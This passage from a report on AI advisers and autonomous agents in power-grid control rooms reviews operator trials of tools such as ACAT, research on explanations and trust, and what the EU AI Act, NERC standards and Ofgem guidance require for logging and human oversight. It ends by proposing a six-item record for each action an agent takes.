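| High voltage in the west (easy) | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
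| Overloads in the west (easy) | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Overload in the south (medium) | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Risk of voltage collapse on long lines (medium) | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
| Voltage collapse in the west (medium) | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Possible blackout (hard) | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

On average he took 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without it, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The order of the runs also distorts the comparison. ACAT seemed to slow him down on four problems, but he worked on three of those with ACAT first, when they were new to him. Only two results are the opposite of what we would expect from the order. He was faster with ACAT on the voltage collapse, although he hadn't seen it before, and slower with it on the southern overload, although he had already seen it. These two results conflict, so the test doesn't show whether ACAT saves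 time.

With ACAT, the engineer solved the southern overload with half as much change to the grid, but he took almost twice as long, checked more and still rated ACAT as less trustworthy than the manual. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because he also did better in an extra run without ACAT. Even if the advice was good, he could not tell without doing much of the work himself.

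His complaints explain why. ACAT identified places by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate every line. It recommended disconnecting customers far too often, and he solved all the problems without disconnecting any. It never suggested switching lines or starting idle power stations, which operators would normally consider first. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it, and he often disregarded the advice. On a scale from 1 to 5, his trust in ACAT was about a point lower than in the manual for five of the seven problems.

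The engineer's distrust was largely justified. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude that more transparency may not be enough to build trust and that developers should also improve the advice. A clear explanation of why ACAT recommended disconnecting customers would still have been useful, but mainly because it would have helped him reject the recommendation sooner. Showing substation names would have been an easy first step.

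The operator made a different kind of error in the voltage-collapse problem. With ACAT available, he used the study program to find a set of actions that removed every violation. On the simulated live grid, he left out one action, switching a reactor, because he was sure it was unnecessary, and some violations remained. A tool should therefore check the actions the operator enters as well as those it recommends.

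A later paper from the same group, *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust* (Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues, 2023), reports broader figures. A person with the adviser made equal or smaller adjustments to the grid than the person alone in 57% of scenarios, and smaller adjustments than the adviser alone in 83%. The second figure is a good argument for keeping a person in charge. The first is weaker evidence for the adviser, since it is only slightly above half. Both percentages may rest on a handful of cases, since four out of seven is 57% and five out of six is 83%.

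### Has anyone varied the explanation itself?

To measure the effect of an explanation, researchers have to give different operators the same advice with different explanations. No trial with grid operators appears to have done this. The GridOptions study had no comparison group, and the ACAT test compared advice with no advice.

CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation* reports that by September 2025 the AI4REALNET project had defined 62 performance indicators, 12 test scenarios, and procedures for measuring operators' trust, workload and experience. Its summary gives no results from operators. In 2026 the project began to release its software as an open platform called AINETUS, which AI4REALNET (2026) describes as combining trained agents, RTE's grid simulator, a task-based screen and an alarm function. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that LF Energy,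 an open-source foundation, hosts the platform. Network companies could use it to run comparable tests, which has been difficult while each company had its own prototype.

Process industries have run larger experiments. *Managing the unexpected* (2025) describes one in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant, with 92 participants in four groups of 23. One group worked with unfiltered alarms, and the best-supported group had an AI adviser. Most participants were young people trained in chemical engineering rather than practising operators. Groups of this size let researchers compare performance, workload and decisions far more reliably than a test with one engineer. But the experiment tested the adviser as a whole, so it can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the reasons given for it.

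*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) reports a randomised trial with 70 people recruited online. All of them judged unexpected or unwanted actions by a trained agent, and 37 also received explanations. The trial tested whether explanations helped people identify what caused the agent's failures, and measured satisfaction, trust and mental effort separately. These are the right things to test for a control room, although the participants had no relevant expertise and no grid was at risk.

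The available results from outside control rooms give little reason to expect a simple benefit from explanations. In Winikoff's experiment, explanations did not significantly increase trust compared with giving none. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that written explanations helped some users, but not others, judge how accurate an AI system was. Both studies concern what people thought of the system, and neither establishes how explanations affect people's ability to detect bad advice.

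A grid trial could measure that directly and also record how operators reach their decision. PNNL plans to log which displays operators open after an event in its training simulator. Fallon (2026), in *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC*, compares the operator's sequence of displays with the best sequence using two scores. Suppose the best sequence is alarms, grid diagram, generation, contingency analysis, and an operator opens alarms, generation, grid diagram, market prices. Three displays match, one is missing and one is superfluous, so the content score is 3 / (3 + 1 + 1) = 0.6. Of the three that match, at most two are in the right order, so the order score is 2/3. If these scores fell whenever operators received a fluent explanation, that would be an early sign of over-reliance, visible even when the advice was right.

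Training may counteract the effect. In PNNL's lesson on AI, also described by Fallon, people sort and annotate cases that a system classified correctly or incorrectly, so that they learn where it tends to fail. An operator who knows that an agent does badly when two lines are out for maintenance has a reason to check it then, whatever explanation is on the screen.

The main obstacle to a proper trial is the operators' time. Suppose an explanation lowers the share of bad advice that operators catch from 60% to 30%, as in the invented example. By the usual statistical standards, researchers would need about 40 judgements of bad advice for each type of display to have a good chance of detecting the drop. Eight operators could each provide five, but if only one recommendation in ten is bad, each would have to judge 50 recommendations per display. At ten minutes each, roughly the length of an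 ACAT trial, comparing three displays would take every operator 25 hours. Judging only prepared recommendations, at two minutes each, would reduce this to five hours. Researchers could save more time by making bad advice more common, but operators would soon expect it and check more carefully than they would at work.

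## What explanations and records do laws and grid rules demand?

Laws and grid rules require records more clearly than explanations. The European Union's AI Act, the North American reliability standards and British guidance for energy companies all keep people responsible for what a supervisory agent does. None of them sets a deadline for telling an operator the agent's reasons. A network company could therefore log every action correctly and still leave its operators unsure of those reasons during an event.

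### Which agents count as high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its main duties on those who supply or use high-risk systems, which include systems intended as safety components in the supply of electricity. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The definition excludes systems that serve only to optimise performance, automate a task or make a service more efficient, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

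An agent that disconnects customers to stop a voltage collapse would almost certainly qualify, because its purpose is to protect the grid. For an agent that only reduces balancing costs, the answer depends on what its mistakes could do. Suppose such an agent may call at most 200 MW of mFRR, and the company always keeps 400 MW of aFRR free. If the agent calls 200 MW that nobody needs, aFRR can remove the surplus. If it may call 1,000 MW, the same mistake leaves a surplus of 600 MW, which could overload lines. The company would then find it much harder to argue that a failure endangers nobody. (Swissgrid's Autopilot is not a pure example, since it also weighs stability, and Switzerland is outside the EU.)

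McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on the European Commission's draft guidelines, reads the rules narrowly. It concludes that to be high-risk, a system must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, which excludes systems that optimise cost. A government must also have designated the network company as a "critical entity", so the same agent could be high-risk at one company and not at another. Another law firm's briefing, Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*, discusses AI in regulated products, which the Act covers by a separate route. It warns that realistic failures can make such a system high-risk whatever its stated purpose.

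The disagreement matters for grids because it is unclear how far the failure test applies beyond products. The amendment supports the wider reading, since its new paragraphs apply to the whole Act. But the entry for electricity still covers only systems "intended to be used" as safety components, and the supplier decides what a system is intended for. A cost-only agent is probably outside the high-risk category as long as other layers of control can contain its worst mistake. A company that relies on this argument should be able to prove it.

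The European Commission's draft examples suggest that it also matters whether a person stands between the software and the grid. Software that warns a control room of a likely outage is not high-risk, partly because it takes no action itself. An imbalance forecast that a person supervises is not high-risk either, although the Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability. The same reasoning could apply to most agents in advisory mode, but not to an agent in autonomous mode. None of the electricity examples covers software that chooses and carries out remedial actions. The closest example is from road traffic, where software that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk and software that only analyses traffic flow is not.

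These examples settle little for now because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The amendment also postponed the duties for this category from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. An agent in service by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is an open question whether retraining changes an agent's design, since the new policy can make different decisions even if the software around it stays the same.

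### What the AI Act would require

The 2026 amendment left the articles on logging, information and human oversight unchanged. Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can trace risks and monitor how it works. The Act lists the minimum contents of a log only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, so the supplier and the network company have to work out what a grid agent's log should contain.

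Articles 19 and 26 of the EU AI Act require providers and deployers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. That could be too short for a major investigation. ENTSO-E published its final report on the April 2025 blackout in 2026, at least eight months after the event. A company should therefore preserve the relevant logs as soon as a serious incident happens.

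Under Article 13, the network company must be able to interpret the system's output and use it appropriately. The supplier's instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and the arrangements for human oversight. They must also describe its ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", so an agent that cannot explain individual actions could still comply.

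Article 14 comes closest to requiring that explanations arrive in time to act on them. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against over-reliance, interpret its output correctly, and override or reverse its decisions. An operator who doesn't know what a new setpoint is for can hardly judge whether to reverse it. The Act sets no deadline in seconds, but it requires oversight to match the system's risks and autonomy. If explanations regularly arrive too late for a reversal to help, the company would have trouble defending its oversight as effective.

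The same article requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. For a grid agent, halting immediately may not be safe. Suppose a plan is to open two lines and then split a substation, and the operator presses stop after the lines have opened. If the agent does nothing more, the overload may be worse than before it acted. Its designers therefore have to decide for every sequence whether stopping means finishing it or undoing it, and before pressing the button, the operator needs to know which will happen.

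Article 86 of the EU AI Act lets people ask for an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI, but it exempts AI used in critical infrastructure. A household that an agent disconnected could not use this right to find out why.

### Operators' authority in North America

NERC's mandatory standards assign responsibility to companies and their staff. TOP-001 requires a company that runs a transmission area to keep it reliable, by acting itself or issuing operating instructions. PER-003 requires the company to staff its real-time positions with certified operators.

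NERC defines an operating instruction as a command by operating personnel, so a setpoint that an agent sends on its own does not seem to be one. Recipients must comply with operating instructions, but a power station that ignored the agent's setpoint would probably not break that rule. If an operator then orders the station back to 400 kilovolts, the rule applies to that order. The operator can therefore overrule the agent, but the standards do not require anyone to tell the operator what the agent was trying to achieve.

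TOP-001 also gives operators authority to approve planned maintenance of control and monitoring equipment. If an agent counts as such equipment, an operator could refuse to let engineers install a retrained version during a storm. This would be useful because the operator may have learned to predict the old version but not the new one.

An agent that acts by itself might also fall under PRC-012, the standard for remedial action schemes, which automatically detect predetermined conditions and respond, for example by disconnecting generation or customers. The owner must submit a scheme for review before putting it into service and again before changing how it functions. Within 120 days of each operation, the owner must also take part in analyzing whether the scheme worked correctly. A rational agent could fit this standard quite well because its plans state the conditions in advance, but a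 trained agent fits badly because nobody wrote down the conditions under which it acts. If regulators applied the standard to a trained agent, each retraining might require a new review.

American guidance on AI is more general. The American Public Power Association summarises a NERC white paper on AI in real-time operations, which links interest in such tools to the growing complexity of the grid but creates no duties. In a March 2026 briefing, the Texas reliability body Texas RE (2026) described AI as applied statistics and computing that "supports human decisions". That description fits an agent in advisory mode but not one that acts while the operator watches. *CISA's AI Guidance to Power Plants* (Wills) explains that the US cybersecurity agency's voluntary principles for power plants begin with understanding AI and considering its use.

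### Britain's guidance on explanations

Ofgem, the British energy regulator, asks for explanations more directly, but as good practice rather than law. Its *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026) recommends that companies record the basis of AI decisions, where necessary in enough detail for others to review the inputs and check the processing. It also says staff should have a way to escalate a decision that looks wrong or opaque. Where AI controls physical equipment, the guidance recommends safeguards that keep the system in a safe state, and training so that operators can recognise a malfunction and intervene.

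In its discussion of pricing and trading, Ofgem adds that companies must be transparent about adjustments AI makes in grid management and able to explain AI's influence in proportion to the risk. The passage is about how companies buy and distribute energy, so it would apply to an agent that only balances costs, which the AI Act may not cover.

Ofgem also lists factors that people may need to know, including what most influenced an output and what the system would have decided in other scenarios, which are in effect attributions and counterfactual explanations. The guidance warns that a malfunction in an opaque system can look exactly like normal operation unless somebody checks it separately. A faulty explanation can likewise look like a sound one, so a company that follows the guidance would still need to test its explanations for faithfulness.

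According to the Association of Meter Operators' *Ofgem AI Reg Lab*, Ofgem concluded from a July 2026 exercise that people and organisations remain accountable however much they automate. The exercise dealt mainly with investment decisions, but NERC's standards apply the same principle to operators.

### The gap in record-keeping

Many companies may not be ready for any of these duties. An expert told the trade publication Utility Dive that most utilities would be unable to work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done and why (Wilden, 2026, *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*). This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. The article is mostly about forecasting demand and prioritising maintenance, where a missing record does less harm than it would after an agent had switched a line.

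New York may soon have better evidence. On 17 September 2026 the state's regulators launched an audit of how gas, water and electric utilities use AI, citing a "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). Utilities will have to report on their AI operations twice a year (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*). King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, mentions inspections, outage modelling and customer service as uses, none of which is real-time control. The reports can show regulators which systems a company has and what has gone wrong with them, but cannot replace a record made at the moment an agent acts.

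### A minimum record for one action

Six items would be enough to reconstruct most actions. No single rule requires this list, but each item helps a company meet at least one of the duties or recommendations above. The example uses the invented low-voltage case, in which an agent raises a power station's setpoint.

| Item | Example | What it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Substation at 388 kV, with sensor and time; 120 megavars in reserve; capacitor listed as unavailable | AI Act logging; Ofgem's review of inputs |
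| Version | Version numbers of the agent and its grid model | Tracing design changes under the AI Act; NERC's review of changed schemes |
| Options rejected | Connecting the capacitor, because it was unavailable | Ofgem's record of the basis of a decision |
| Checks passed | Predicted voltage of 393 kV; no limit broken after any single failure | Ofgem's safeguards; evidence of N-1 security |
| Action | Setpoint raised from 400 to 408 kV at 14:20:02 | AI Act logging; NERC's analysis of each operation |
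| Operator's response | Message displayed at 14:20:03; action left in place at 14:20:50 | AI Act oversight; the operator's authority under NERC's standards |

The last item should include the exact text on the operator's screen. Without it, an investigator cannot tell whether the operator ignored a good explanation or followed a misleading one. If the agent chooses partly at random, the record also needs the random numbers it used, or engineers may get a different action when they rerun the decision. A language model hosted by an outside company is harder to rerun, because the company may withdraw the version the agent used. The network company should therefore keep the model's complete input and output.

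The agent should also record its decisions not to act, since investigators may ask why it did nothing. Storing the data is practical. If an agent reads 100,000 measurements every five minutes, and each takes 16 bytes including its timestamp, then each set of readings takes 1.6 megabytes. Six months of readings take about 84 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

An operator with 15 seconds to read cannot search such a record, so software has to select a few facts from it and put them into a message such as "Raised the power station to 408 kV to bring the substation above 390. Capacitor unavailable. 50 megavars of reserve left. Will hold until the evening peak has passed." The message takes 7 seconds to read at four words a second.

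The six items leave out two parts of that message: the goal and how long the agent will pursue it. A rational agent's software can add the goal from its trace, and the duration too if a programmer wrote it into the plan. A trained agent stores neither, so its record can include all six items and still give no reason for the decision. Engineers can use the record to rerun the decision and test possible reasons, but this may take hours, and the operator has to act sooner. Even plain facts can go unused, as the regional coordinator's breaker alarms did in the 2003 blackout.
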